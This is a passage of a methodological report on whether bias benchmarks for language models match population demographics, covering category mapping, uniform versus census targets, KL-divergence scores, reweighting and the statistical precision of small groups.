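The last two rows are both consistent. They differ because the 1997 standard counts Middle Eastern people as White, while the 2024 standard counts them separately. The extra prompts about Middle Eastern people partly make up for the shortage of prompts about other White people under the 1997 standard. When Middle Eastern people are counted separately, their share of the prompts is 17 times their share of the population.

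### Categories in another country

The US categories don't carry over to other countries. The 2021 census of England and Wales asked about ethnic group in one question with 19 response options, which the published tables combine into five groups. The population was 81.7% White, 9.3% Asian, 4.0% Black, 2.9% Mixed or Multiple and 2.1% Other. "Arab" belongs to the Other group. There is no Hispanic category, so the answers of people from Latin America are spread over several groups.

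Each of these differences requires a new decision from the auditor. "Arabic" now correctly goes to "Other", and "Multiracial" has its own category instead of being grouped into a remainder. The three Hispanic descriptors could go to "Other" or be dropped, though neither choice is quite right. If the audit's other assignments stay the same, the race prompts in HolisticBias would score 1.74 with these descriptors in "Other" and 1.47 with them dropped. The shortage of White prompts is also worse against this population than against the US reference.

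Translation causes similar difficulties. When Costa-jussà and colleagues extended HolisticBias to other languages, they left out descriptors specific to the United States, such as "Cuban-American", and also left out "American Indian" because it overlapped with "Native American". These omissions are sensible for translation, but they change the list to be mapped, so a dictionary written for the English version has to be revised before it can be reused.

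### Making a mapping open to checking

The simplest remedy is to publish the whole dictionary, including the dropped descriptors and the number of prompts for each. A reason for each assignment makes it much easier to dispute one entry without redoing the audit. For a US reference in the 1997 format, with "Other" holding everyone outside the four largest groups, part of it might look like this:

| Descriptor | Category | Reason |
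|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | White | Included in the 1997 definition of White |
| Native American | Other | Part of the residual in the reference |
| Aboriginal | Dropped | No clear place in the US categories |
| Afro-Latine | ½ Black, ½ Hispanic | Belongs to both |

The last row uses *fractional assignment*, in which the auditor divides each descriptor's prompts among the categories using weights that add up to 1. Suppose HolisticBias had an additional descriptor, "Afro-Latine", with 797 prompts. The race score would be 0.889 if all of them went to Black, 0.850 if all went to Hispanic and 0.860 with an even split. The even split scores below the midpoint of the other two, 0.869. Because the KL divergence is convex, dividing a descriptor can never give a higher score than the weighted average of the all-or-nothing scores.

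Equal weights are a convention, and survey data can sometimes provide better ones. An auditor who separates other faiths from the unaffiliated could use Pew's figure for Jewish adults to assign 73% of the weight for "Jewish" to other faiths and 27% to the unaffiliated. This is an improvement only if the prompts refer to Jewish people in general. "Hasidic" names a religious movement, so it should go entirely to other faiths.

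In this small example, the choice between Black and Hispanic changes the score by 0.04, while the Middle Eastern descriptors could change it by 0.6, so the most debatable assignment isn't necessarily the most important. An auditor with limited time should first check the descriptors in the smallest reference categories, where a few prompts have the largest effect on the score.

Having two people write the mapping independently from the same definitions also helps. Agreement between them is reassuring, but the usual statistics can give too favourable an impression. Two mappers might agree on ten of the twelve race descriptors but assign "Middle Eastern" and "Arabic" differently, one to "Other" and the other to White. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, would be 0.79. Zhang and colleagues call a lower value, 0.663, "moderate to substantial" agreement when assessing the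 people who labelled StereoSet. Yet the two mappings would give scores of 0.926 and 0.304. The mappers should therefore compare their scores as well as their assignments, and discuss the descriptors that cause the difference.

If disagreement about a mapping remains, the auditor can report the lowest and highest scores across all defensible mappings. A mapping is defensible only if it follows the reference's definitions, so placing "Middle Eastern" under "Other" isn't defensible when the reference uses the 1997 format. Scores that use different sets of categories belong in separate ranges, because merging categories can by itself lower a score.

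If the four "Other" descriptors for race are all Indigenous terms, the main doubt is about "Aboriginal", and dropping it lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.73. An equal number of prompts for each category would score 0.55, so HolisticBias is further from the US population than an equal split, with or without "Aboriginal". If two of the four are instead "Middle Eastern" and "Arabic", the consistent score is 0.30, and HolisticBias is closer to the population than an equal split.

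## Uniform targets where statistics are missing

Zhang and colleagues found no reliable population statistics for some axes of HolisticBias, including ability, age and body type, so they used a uniform target. They report scores of 0.0276 for ability and 0.0000 for age, which they interpret as "approximate coverage balance". They also applied uniform targets to the pronouns in Winogender (score 0) and to the version of HONEST with eight identity categories (score 0.3970).

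A uniform target lets an auditor compute a score for any axis, but the score no longer compares the benchmark with a population.

### What the score measures

With K categories, each has a reference share of 1/K, and the formula becomes

B_rep = Σ_a P_D(a) × log[K × P_D(a)] = log K + Σ_a P_D(a) × log P_D(a) = log K − H

The log K comes out of the sum because the dataset shares add up to 1. H is the *entropy* of the dataset distribution, −Σ_a P_D(a) × log P_D(a). It is zero if all the prompts are in one category and reaches its maximum, log K, if every category has the same number of prompts. The score therefore ranges from 0 for an even benchmark to log K for one that covers a single category.

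Apart from K, the formula contains only the benchmark's own shares, and the score doesn't depend on which group has which share. If the queer-gender prompts in HONEST (38.3%) and the non-queer ones (2.1%) swapped shares, the score would still be 0.3970, although the benchmark would be very different.

The score is easier to interpret as an *effective number of categories*, K × exp(−B_rep) for a score in nats. This is the number of equal-sized categories that would have the same entropy. It is 5.4 out of eight for HONEST and three out of three for Winogender. The ability score corresponds to 97% of however many categories Zhang and colleagues used, but they don't list the categories for ability or age. This omission matters because a template benchmark automatically scores close to zero if the auditor treats each descriptor as its own category.

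Van der Linden and colleagues also calculated entropy for their generated workers, but they compared it with the entropy of the real workforce in the same occupation. A model can therefore match their standard without producing equal numbers of male and female nurses.

### The target decides the verdict

WinoBias is perfectly even across its occupations, and Winogender is perfectly even across its pronouns. Zhang and colleagues find a "strong mismatch" in WinoBias but "no representativeness bias with respect to gender" in Winogender, because they compared WinoBias with labour statistics and Winogender with a uniform target.

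Winogender would score about 0.91 nats against a population that is 1% non-binary and otherwise split equally between men and women. This matches the earlier "genderfluid" example for HolisticBias, since each of three categories again has a third of the sentences. The 1% is only an illustration, and the comparison assumes that the "they" sentences represent non-binary people, which is debatable because singular "they" can refer to anyone whose gender the speaker doesn't know or doesn't mention.

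The table recomputes some of the survey's other scores with a uniform target.

| Benchmark and axis | Population reference | Uniform target |
|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, race | 0.926 | 0.100 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, race | 0.273 | 0.412 |
| HolisticBias, religion | 0.071 | 0.006 |
| WinoBias, occupation | 0.160 | 0 |
| Winogender, gender | 0.91 (illustrative) | 0 |

On race, HolisticBias is much further from the US population than RealToxicityPrompts but much closer to a uniform distribution, so changing the target reverses their order. Zhang and colleagues compared race with the US population, but ability and age with a uniform target. HolisticBias's low scores for ability and age therefore can't show that these axes are more representative than race, which would also score fairly well against a uniform target.

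The advice given with the HONEST score has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues recommend weighting or subsampling the prompts "if population-level parity is required". Weighting the eight categories equally would bring the score to zero and raise the non-queer category from 2.1% to 12.5%. But in their reference for RedditBias, 92.8% of people are straight, so equal weights wouldn't come close to population parity.

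### Equal shares of which categories?

A uniform target also depends on how the auditor divides the axis. For example, an invented benchmark has 100 prompts about adults, with 25 for each of four age groups: 18 to 34, 35 to 64, 65 to 79, and 80 and over.

| Categories | Target for people 65 and over | Actual share | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–64, 65+ | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 18–34, 35–64, 65+ | 33.3% | 50% | 0.059 |
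| 18–34, 35–64, 65–79, 80+ | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| As above, plus under 18 | 40% | 50% | 0.223 |

The prompts are the same in every row, but the benchmark is perfectly balanced with two categories, unbalanced with three and perfectly balanced again with four. In the last row, the fifth category has no prompts, so the entropy stays the same while log K rises from log 4 to log 5. A uniform target can penalise the omission of a group only if the auditor lists that group.

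With a census reference, the share of people aged 65 and over doesn't depend on how finely the auditor divides them, so merging categories can't raise the score against such a fixed reference. With a uniform target, merging can raise the score because the auditor recalculates the equal shares after each merger. In the example, merging the two oldest groups raises the score from 0 to 0.059.

HONEST probably works the same way. One way to reproduce the published score of 0.397 is to divide a 47-term list into categories of 18, 11, 6, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1 terms. If this is the actual division, merging the two smallest categories would lower the score to 0.293, and merging the two largest would raise it to 0.673.

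The same difficulty arises in philosophy with the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The classic objection is that the result depends on how one lists the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing about the colour of a book could give "red" a probability of one half by listing "red" and "not red", or one third by listing "red", "blue" and "any other colour", and would have no reason to prefer either list.

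An auditor usually knows more than someone guessing the colour of an unseen book. Even without a precise estimate of how many people are non-binary, we know that they aren't a third of the population, which is the share a uniform target over three gender categories would give them.

Official categories don't settle the question either, because statisticians have to choose them too. In a consultation on the UK's standard ethnicity question, the Government Statistical Service (2025) received requests for more than 180 additional groups. It can't include them all, partly because a longer question is more complicated to answer, takes up more space on paper forms and makes comparisons over time harder. A uniform target would give each group 5.3% with the 19 options in the 2021 census of England and Wales, but only about 0.5% if 180 more were added.

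### Age, ability and body type

Censuses routinely record age, so it is surprising to see it described as lacking reliable statistics. The Office for National Statistics' *Census 2031* (2025), a consultation document for the next census of England and Wales, lists age as an essential topic. Users need it by single year as well as in bands, so an auditor can usually build a reference for whatever age groups a benchmark has.

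The disability rates quoted earlier imply a rough age distribution for the United States, because the rate for all ages is an average of the rates for each group, weighted by group size. About 22.2% of the population is under 18, 61.4% is aged 18 to 64, and 16.4% is 65 or over. A benchmark with equal numbers of prompts for these three groups would score 0 against a uniform target and 0.17 nats against the population.

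Statistics on disability exist too. Zhang and colleagues themselves use a disabled share of 22.1% for CrowS-Pairs, although that figure depends on how disability is defined. If nine in ten of the ability prompts in HolisticBias mention a disability, their score against this reference would be 1.06 nats instead of 0.0276.

A better argument is that the statistics are missing in the form an auditor needs. Ability descriptors often name particular disabilities, and a person can have more than one, so figures for separate conditions overlap and don't add up to 100%. Body type is harder still, because health agencies measure height and weight but don't count how many people are "curvy", one of the descriptors in HolisticBias.

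*Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) cites official sources for all three axes: the US Department of Labor for ability, the Census Bureau for age and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for body type. It uses these sources to choose groups for a benchmark, not to set the groups' shares. Still, an auditor who calls such statistics unavailable should explain which categories were missing and where they looked.

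### Gender identity and sexual orientation

Official statistics on gender identity and sexual orientation are more recent and less settled. The 2021 census of England and Wales introduced voluntary questions on both. Diss Express' *Planning under way for 2031 census of England and Wales* reports that around 1.5 million people, or 3%, identified as LGB+ (lesbian, gay, bisexual or another minority orientation). About 262,000 people, or 0.5% of those aged 16 and over, reported a gender identity different from their sex registered at birth.

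The second figure is less reliable than it first appeared. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of statistics on gender identity* (2024) concludes that the question "did not work as intended". Some people seem to have found it confusing and given answers that didn't reflect their identity, and this was more likely among people whose first language isn't English. Scotland asked a different question in its census and doesn't seem to have had the same problem.

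The regulator thought it highly likely that misunderstanding by itself made the estimate too high. But other errors could offset this. For example, trans people may have been more likely than others to skip a voluntary question. The Office for National Statistics could not quantify all of the uncertainty or say whether the total was too high or too low.

Gregory (2024), in *Better understanding the strengths and limitations of gender identity statistics*, explains that the Office for National Statistics asked to reclassify its gender identity figures from the 2021 census as "official statistics in development". The Office for Statistics Regulation supported the change, so the figures lost their accreditation as official statistics but remained available. The regulator considered the national estimate of about 1 in 200 unlikely to be materially misleading because it agrees with other sources,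 including the Scottish census. It was less confident about local figures and other detailed breakdowns. All other census results, including those on sexual orientation, kept their accreditation.

For a national comparison, an auditor in England and Wales has an accredited figure for sexual orientation and a rough but usable one for gender identity. The gender identity figure, 0.5%, covers trans men and trans women as well as non-binary people, so using it as the non-binary share would be too high if the census total is right.

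Better figures may follow. *Australia adds optional gender identity and sexual orientation questions to census* (Mcguirk, 2026) reports that the country's August 2026 census included questions on both topics for the first time, open to people aged 16 and over. The gender question offered "nonbinary" as an answer and a space for people to write their own term, so its categories are closer to those in many benchmarks. In April 2026, the Office for National Statistics was still evaluating responses about the content of the 2031 census in England and Wales.

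In the United States, statistics on gender can be missing from one source and available, with some uncertainty, in another. Zhang and colleagues had a figure for the share of LGBTQ+ people, while the federal labour-force figures that van der Linden and colleagues used have no non-binary category.

### Equal attention as a goal

Equal shares can also be a deliberate choice, even when population statistics exist. An auditor may want to test each group equally, so that an average over the prompts doesn't depend mostly on how a model treats the majority. Equal numbers also affect statistical precision. Van der Linden and colleagues treat labour statistics as a description of the workforce, not an ideal, and warn that reproducing them can make existing inequities seem natural.

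Himelstein and colleagues' Silenced Bias Benchmark uses a uniform target in this way. It has 4,800 multiple-choice questions, combining 30 descriptions of people, 16 demographic categories (called axes in this report) and 10 ways of wording the question. Each question asks which of ten groups is most likely to fit a description, such as "a strong job candidate" or "a healthcare scammer". Every question lists all ten groups as options, in random order, so the mix of groups is uniform by design.

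The researchers used KL divergence to compare the model's answers with a uniform distribution. A model that favoured no group would choose each of the ten about 10% of the time and score 0, while one that always gave the same answer would score ln 10, or 2.30 nats. With its refusals suppressed, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose "American" as the strong job candidate in 91% of its answers, 810% more often than the uniform rate. It chose "Black" as the prisoner likely to reoffend in 56% of its answers, 460% more often than the uniform rate.

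The uniform target makes sense here because the questions give no information about any individual, and the researchers want to know whether the model favours a group anyway. Some of their axes have no corresponding population. One consists of labels such as "Person A" and "Person B", which serve as a baseline, and another consists of made-up words.

Even so, the result depends on which groups are listed. One example question offers ten nationalities: American, Iranian, Russian, Iraqi, British, Indian, Ukrainian, Chinese, Israeli and French. Choosing among these with equal probability would give a Middle Eastern nationality 30% of the time and never an African one.

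The argument for equal shares is also weaker for the benchmark's neutral descriptions, such as "a person who drinks water". Far more of the world's water drinkers are Indian or Chinese than Israeli, so a model that answered in proportion to population would appear biased. Himelstein and colleagues suggest that future versions could replace the uniform target with distributions that depend on context.

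If a benchmark's prompts should give groups equal attention, they should do so for race and gender as well as for ability and age. An auditor could report two scores for every axis, one for evenness and one for the match with the population. Using a uniform target only where statistics are hard to find mixes the two goals in one set of numbers, so the axes can't be compared.

### Working with uncertain references

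When the available figures are imprecise, an auditor can use the best survey estimate and report its error range. The range should include more than sampling error. A census has little sampling error at the national level, but the gender-identity figures for England and Wales show that a confusing question can cause much larger errors. The auditor has to judge how wide to make the range and explain why.

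The auditor can then compute the score for every plausible reference and report an interval. Suppose the non-binary share is between 0.05% and 1%, with everyone else split equally between men and women. The table compares Winogender with an invented benchmark in which 25% of the sentences use "they" and the rest are split equally between "he" and "she".

| Non-binary share in the reference | Winogender | Benchmark with 25% "they" |
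|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.90 | 1.34 |
| 0.5% | 1.13 | 0.77 |
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Winogender's score could be anywhere from 0.91 to 1.90. That range is too wide to rank many benchmarks precisely, but it rules out a close match with the population. The invented benchmark's interval overlaps Winogender's, but its score is lower at every reference share, so the auditor should compare benchmarks at each reference share instead of checking whether their intervals overlap.

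The KL divergence is a convex function of the reference, so an auditor can find the highest score by checking only the two ends of the range. A reference share of zero makes the score infinite, so an auditor who can't rule out a share near zero has no useful upper bound on the score.

A third option is to publish the counts and no score. "240 sentences each with 'he', 'she' and 'they'" describes Winogender's gender coverage completely, and readers can compare it with any population. For ability in HolisticBias, a list of descriptors with the number of prompts for each would be much more informative than a score of 0.0276, because it would show which disabilities the benchmark includes and omits.

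Van der Linden and colleagues gave no score for non-binary people, and explained that they did so because of limits in the available data, not because of a view about which identities matter. An auditor who does the same should still report how many prompts mention the excluded group.

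## Whether a bias benchmark should match the population

In a benchmark that matches the population, each group counts towards the average in proportion to its size, but there may be too few prompts about small groups to measure how a model treats them. Researchers can avoid most of this conflict by including enough prompts about each group for a precise estimate, then weighting the results by each group's share of the population.

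### The case for matching

Suppose a researcher records whether a model's response to each prompt is biased, and r_a is the rate of biased responses to prompts about group a. The rate for the whole benchmark is

pooled rate = Σ_a P_D(a) × r_a

The weights are each group's share of the dataset. If a researcher wants to know how often the model would give biased responses when people mention groups in proportion to the groups' sizes, the weights should instead be the population shares, P_P(a). A skewed mix of prompts then gives the wrong answer unless the model treats all the groups alike.

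The weights also affect what developers work on. In StereoSet, where race has 46.3% of the items and religion 3.8%, cutting the rate of stereotyped answers by ten points on race lowers the pooled rate by 4.6 points, but the same improvement on religion lowers it by only 0.4. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model can therefore look fairer overall while remaining biased on the less common axes. Kraft and colleagues similarly think that general question-answering benchmarks encourage developers to serve "a privileged few".

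Matching the population doesn't remove this incentive. In a benchmark with the five-way US race shares used earlier, a ten-point improvement for White people lowers the pooled rate by 5.9 points, but the same improvement for the 2.1% residual group lowers it by only 0.2 points. A developer who cared only about the pooled score would have even less reason to work on the smallest group than under equal shares.

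The case for matching also depends on the prompts resembling real requests in other ways, and they usually don't. The crowdworkers who wrote CrowS-Pairs set out to produce stereotypes, so a model that chooses the stereotyped sentence in 60% of the pairs won't necessarily produce stereotypes in 60% of its conversations.

### Which results depend on the mix

Suppose two hypothetical models are tested on a benchmark with prompts about Black people and prompts about everyone else. Model A gives biased responses to 30% of the prompts about Black people and 10% of the others. Model B gives biased responses to 18% of the prompts in each group.

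| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate for Black people | 30% | 18% |
| Rate for everyone else | 10% | 18% |
| Pooled rate, equal shares | 20% | 18% |
| Pooled rate, shares of 13.6% and 86.4% | 12.7% | 18% |
| Gap between the groups | 20 points | 0 |

Changing the shares lowers Model A's pooled rate from 20% to 12.7% and makes it look better than Model B instead of worse. The models' ranking switches when prompts about Black people make up 40% of the benchmark. Each group's rate and the 20-point gap between the groups stay the same with any mix that includes both.

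Both rankings are valid. At population shares, Model A produces fewer biased responses in total, but Black people receive them three times as often as everyone else. A researcher who cares about the total should use the population-weighted rate, while one who cares about equal treatment should look at the gap between groups. The gap alone isn't enough either, since a model that gave biased responses to every prompt would have a gap of zero.

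Changing the mix of groups leaves each group's rate the same only if the prompts added or removed are of the same kind as the rest. If the existing prompts about Black people concern crime and the added ones concern school exams, the rate for Black people may change as well.

Some measures that compare groups still depend on the mix of people in the dataset. *Precision* is the share of a classifier's positive labels that are correct. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of nurses of either sex and wrongly labels 2% of everyone else as nurses. Among 1,000 women, of whom 100 are nurses, it applies the label 98 times and is right 80 times, for a precision of 82%. Among 1,000 men, of whom 10 are nurses, it applies the label about 28 times and is right 8 times, for a precision of 29%. The error rates are identical for both sexes, so the gap comes entirely from the number of nurses in each group.

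A real classifier shows the same pattern. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) trained a model to predict people's occupations from short biographies and tested it on three versions of the test set. In the original, over 90% of the nurses are women. The researchers balanced the other two so that every occupation had equal numbers of women and men, repeating some biographies in one version and deleting some in the other.

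| Measure of the gap between women and men | Original | Balanced by repetition | Balanced by deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 2.35 | 2.41 | 2.38 |
| False positive rate | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Precision | 1.87 | 2.59 | 3.69 |
| Independence | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first three rows add up the gaps over all occupations. The gaps in error rates barely change, but the precision gap nearly doubles in one of the balanced sets. *Independence* measures whether predictions are unrelated to gender. In the original test set, even a perfect classifier would fail this test because the occupations are related to gender.

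The choice of test set can also reverse a conclusion. In the original set, the precision gap for an occupation correlated at 0.71 with the share of women in that occupation's training data. In the balanced sets, the correlations were −0.80 and −0.89. Orgad and Belinkov recommend measuring bias with balanced test sets, which differ from the real workforce for most occupations.

### Precision for small groups

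The main argument against matching is statistical. If a model gives biased responses at rate r, the rate measured from n independent prompts has a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of √[r(1 − r)/n], which is largest when r is 50%. The table shows this largest value, in percentage points, for three ways of dividing 1,000 prompts among the five US race categories.

| Group | In proportion to population | Equal numbers | 100 each, the rest in proportion |
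|---|---|---|---|
| White | 589 prompts (2.1) | 200 prompts (3.5) | 395 prompts (2.5) |
| Hispanic | 191 (3.6) | 200 (3.5) | 196 (3.6) |
| Black | 136 (4.3) | 200 (3.5) | 168 (3.9) |
| Asian | 63 (6.3) | 200 (3.5) | 131 (4.4) |
| Other | 21 (10.9) | 200 (3.5) | 110 (4.8) |
| Population average | (1.6) | (2.3) | (1.7) |

The proportional benchmark has only 21 prompts for "Other", so it can reliably detect only large gaps for that group. The standard error for a comparison between "Other" and White people is 11.1 points, so a real gap would have to be about 31 points to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level. With equal numbers of prompts per group, a gap of 14 points would be enough. A proportional benchmark would need about 9,500 prompts to include 200 for the smallest group.

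Equal numbers also have a drawback, which is that they make the population-weighted average less precise. Its standard error (last row) is larger with equal numbers because White people make up most of the population but only a fifth of the prompts. For estimating that average, the 1,000 equally divided prompts give the same precision as about 490 proportional ones.

The last column gives each group 100 prompts and divides the remaining 500 in proportion to population. This reduces the error for "Other" by more than half, with hardly any loss of precision in the population average. For a benchmark that reports both group results and a population average, this seems better than either a strictly proportional split or an equal one.

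These figures are calculated as if the prompts were independent, so the real standard errors would be larger for a benchmark built from templates. Writing more varied prompts would reduce these errors more than adding nouns to the same templates.

### Reweighting the results

*Post-stratification* corrects the mix after the model has answered. The researcher calculates the rate for each group and then averages these rates using population shares:

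reweighted rate = Σ_a P_P(a) × r_a

This is the same as weighting each prompt about group a by P_P(a)/P_D(a). In the equally divided benchmark, each prompt about White people gets a weight of 2.9 and each prompt about "Other" gets a weight of about 0.1.

Survey researchers often combine oversampling with weights of this kind. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard give the example of a study of suicide attempts in the United States. The underlying survey oversampled Black people, Hispanic people and adults aged 18 to 24, and its weights restored the proportions of the civilian population. The researchers therefore had enough people to study these groups and could still make estimates for the whole country.

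*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) uses post-stratification to evaluate language models, though its strata are not identity groups. It rewrites benchmark prompts in the styles of different personas, and some rewrites fail. If difficult prompts failed more often, the remaining set would be easier than the original benchmark. To correct for this, the paper sorts the original prompts into ten clusters by how well models perform on them and weights each cluster by its share of the original benchmark.

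Post-stratification can't supply results for a group with no prompts, because there is no rate to weight. The two racial groups in the Equity Evaluation Corpus make up 72.5% of the US reference. If a system gave biased responses to 30% of the sentences with African-American names and 10% of those with European-American names, these groups would contribute 0.136 × 30% + 0.589 × 10%, or about 10.0%, to the population rate. The remaining 27.5% of the population could add from 0 to 27.5 percentage points, so the overall rate could be anywhere between 10.0% and 37.5%.

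Researchers can narrow this range only by making an assumption or adding prompts. Rescaling the two known groups' shares to total 100% gives 13.8%, but this assumes that the system treats everyone else like the average of those two groups. Merging the missing groups with an existing one requires a similar assumption. Reporting a result for the covered groups alone is safer.

A group with very few prompts causes a milder form of the same problem. Hispanic people account for 4.5% of the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts but 19.1% of the reference population, so each prompt about them would get a weight of more than four. Unusual results on a few prompts can then change the average noticeably. Prompts that mention no group need a separate decision about their weight, because they have no corresponding population share.

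Weights also correct only the demographic characteristics that the researcher includes. Weighting by race and gender together would correct the mix of men and women within each race, but it requires results for each combination and splits small groups into smaller ones.

### Miniature and coverage samples in an experiment

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard tested the choice between a miniature and coverage on data from the US Census Bureau's 2018 American Community Survey. They trained linear regression models to predict the logarithm of a person's income from nine features, including age, education, working hours, sex and race. For California, they split 195,665 people into five equal parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four.

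From each training set of about 156,500 people, they drew three samples of about 31,300:

- A miniature, with random draws in proportion to population from 54 combinations of age group, sex and race.
- A density sample, in which people with unusual combinations of features had a higher chance of selection.
- A sample from a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours sets of people who differ from one another.

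The density and determinantal samples aim for coverage. The miniature's racial diversity was equivalent to about 3.3 equal-sized groups out of nine, compared with 6.2 for the density sample and 7.0 for the determinantal one. (These are the effective numbers of categories implied by the published entropies.)

| Training data | Prediction error | Demographic disparity | Equalized-odds disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
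| All the training data | 0.7912 | 0.2286 | 0.0016 |
| Miniature | 0.7915 | 0.2401 | 0.0017 |
| Density sample | 0.8321 | 0.1637 | 0.0010 |
| Determinantal sample | 0.7989 | 0.2144 | 0.0015 |

The error is the mean squared error on the Californian test data. The disparities compare White people, who make up 62.2% of the California data, with Native Americans, who make up 0.9%. *Demographic disparity* measures how much the distribution of predicted incomes depends on group. *Equalized-odds disparity* measures the same dependence among people with the same actual income. Lower is better in all three columns.

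Training on the miniature gave almost the same accuracy as training on the full data, with a fifth of the people. Training on the density sample raised the error by about 5% compared with the miniature, but reduced demographic disparity by about a third. The determinantal sample had smaller effects in the same directions, and its reduction in disparity was not much larger than the variation between the five repetitions.

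When the researchers applied the California models elsewhere, the density model was more accurate than the miniature model in 41 of the 50 other places (49 states and Puerto Rico), with an average improvement of 4%. When the task was only to predict whether income exceeded $50,000, it was more accurate in 43. Among models trained on Massachusetts data, the miniature model was also more accurate in Massachusetts but less accurate elsewhere.

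Coverage sampling won't always help small groups. The density method selects records that look unusual, so it finds a marginalised group only if the group's members differ from other people on the recorded features. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard mention earlier work on image collections in which sampling for visual variety did not necessarily improve gender balance.

These experiments are on training data for models that use tables of numbers. They apply to bias benchmarks only by analogy, because a benchmark affects what researchers can measure, not what the model learns. Still, benchmarks involve a similar trade-off between precision for the majority and information about everyone else. A benchmark with enough prompts for each group is also easier to reuse in another country, because researchers can reweight the groups.

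### Whether the score predicts distorted results

If a high B_rep is a warning about a benchmark's results, it should indicate how reweighting would change them. It sets an upper limit on that change, since the pooled rate can differ from the population-weighted rate by at most the total variation distance times the difference between the highest and lowest group rates. For Model A, the distance is 0.364 and the rates differ by 20 points, and their product, 7.3 points, is the full change.

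Pinsker's inequality connects this limit to B_rep. The total variation distance is at most √(B_rep/2), with B_rep measured in nats. A score close to zero therefore guarantees that the mix has little effect on the pooled rate, but a high score doesn't show that the effect is large, because the effect is zero if a model treats every group alike.

High scores can also exaggerate the difference between benchmarks. On race, HolisticBias scores 3.4 times as high as RealToxicityPrompts, but its total variation distance (0.43) is only 1.4 times as high. If a model's group rates spanned 20 points, the largest possible distortion would be 8.6 points for HolisticBias and 6.2 points for RealToxicityPrompts. The actual distortion could even be larger for RealToxicityPrompts.

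Nobody seems to have published a study that reweights a bias benchmark to population shares and compares the models' scores and ranking before and after. Zhang and colleagues recommend reweighting StereoSet or reporting its domains separately, but they base their warning on the dataset's composition, not on a change in any model's results. Anyone who has the results for each group could make the comparison with a few multiplications per model.

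A benchmark's composition can affect its bias scores. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) rebuilt a template benchmark for gender and occupation from random subsets of its 164 occupation words, drawing 100 subsets at each of three sizes (10%, 25% and 50% of the words). The ranges of bias scores for different models overlapped, so some subsets could reverse the models' ranking. Scores varied less with larger subsets. This variation came from the choice of occupations, so comparing the benchmark's gender mix with the census would not have detected it.

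Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, found something similar with the gender items in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. They corrected faulty items and rewrote the pairs so that only the gender changed, which left 223 items from StereoSet and 187 from CrowS-Pairs. They then used both benchmarks to score BERT and related models, including versions with bias-reduction methods. If the benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models similarly.

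| Version of the two benchmarks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.325 |
| Corrected | 0.447 |
| Corrected and balanced | 0.667 |

In the last row, the datasets are also balanced by type of stereotype: personality traits, attitudes and beliefs, behaviour, or physical appearance. StereoSet had emphasised traits, and CrowS-Pairs behaviour. Because every corrected pair swaps the gender, the balance of men and women is essentially the same in the last two rows, and so is B_rep for gender. The benchmarks agreed more closely after they were balanced by stereotype type, which the representativeness score doesn't measure.

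The evidence from general ability tests is mixed. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes 100 simulations that built test sets of 1,000 questions in four ways, including drawing at random and matching the mix of subjects in Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. The choice of mix changed scores and rankings, and sometimes which model a user would select.

By contrast, *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) found that 15 models kept the same ranking under three weightings of MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. One gave every subject equal weight, one weighted subjects by their number of questions, and one doubled the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The scores changed, but the top model stayed about ten points ahead of the second. Moderate changes in weights can easily reorder models with similar scores, but a lead that large is hard to reverse. Both studies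 weight school subjects and other topics, so they show the effects reweighting can have but not how often it would change the results of a bias benchmark.

### Bias in realistic use

A benchmark with a perfect mix of identities can still fail to predict how a model behaves in practice. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis et al., 2025) compares a standard test of gender and occupation with three more realistic tasks. The standard test gives a model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compares the probabilities of male and female words coming next. It uses 20 mostly male occupations and 20 mostly female ones.

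For the realistic tasks, models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given occupation, short profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. The researchers recorded whether each text was mainly about a male or female character. They calculated three measures for every task:

- *Neutrality*, the average distance from an even split between men and women.
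- *Skew*, the overall tendency towards men.
- *Stereotype*, the tendency to match each occupation's majority gender.

They then ranked seven models (three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM) on the standard test and on each realistic task. If the standard test predicted behaviour on the realistic tasks, the rankings would be similar.

| Realistic task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
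| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The nine rank correlations average 0.12. In all nine comparisons, the least biased model on the standard test was different from the least biased model on the realistic task, although random choices would have agreed about once in seven attempts. Results on one realistic task didn't predict results on the others well either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18, so a good result for bedtime stories is little help in choosing a model for English lessons.

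Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. A single rank correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so even 0.57 is compatible with chance. The models are also old, and the study covers only two genders and one kind of bias. Lum and colleagues add that they haven't validated their tasks as measures of real use. Their results still mean that anyone relying on a standard benchmark needs evidence that it predicts the behaviour of interest, though they don't prove that such benchmarks are useless.

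Matching the population is unlikely to supply that evidence. The standard test already compares men and women for every occupation, so neither is missing. Weighting the 40 occupations by employment instead of equally would help only if the test predicted behaviour for individual occupations and the average hid it. Lum and colleagues checked the occupations separately for the Llama 2 models and found no such relationship. The more likely problem is that predicting the next word and writing a story are different tasks.

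### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires representative data for high-risk AI systems, but it doesn't require the data to match the census. These systems include those for uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and certain systems in regulated products such as medical devices.

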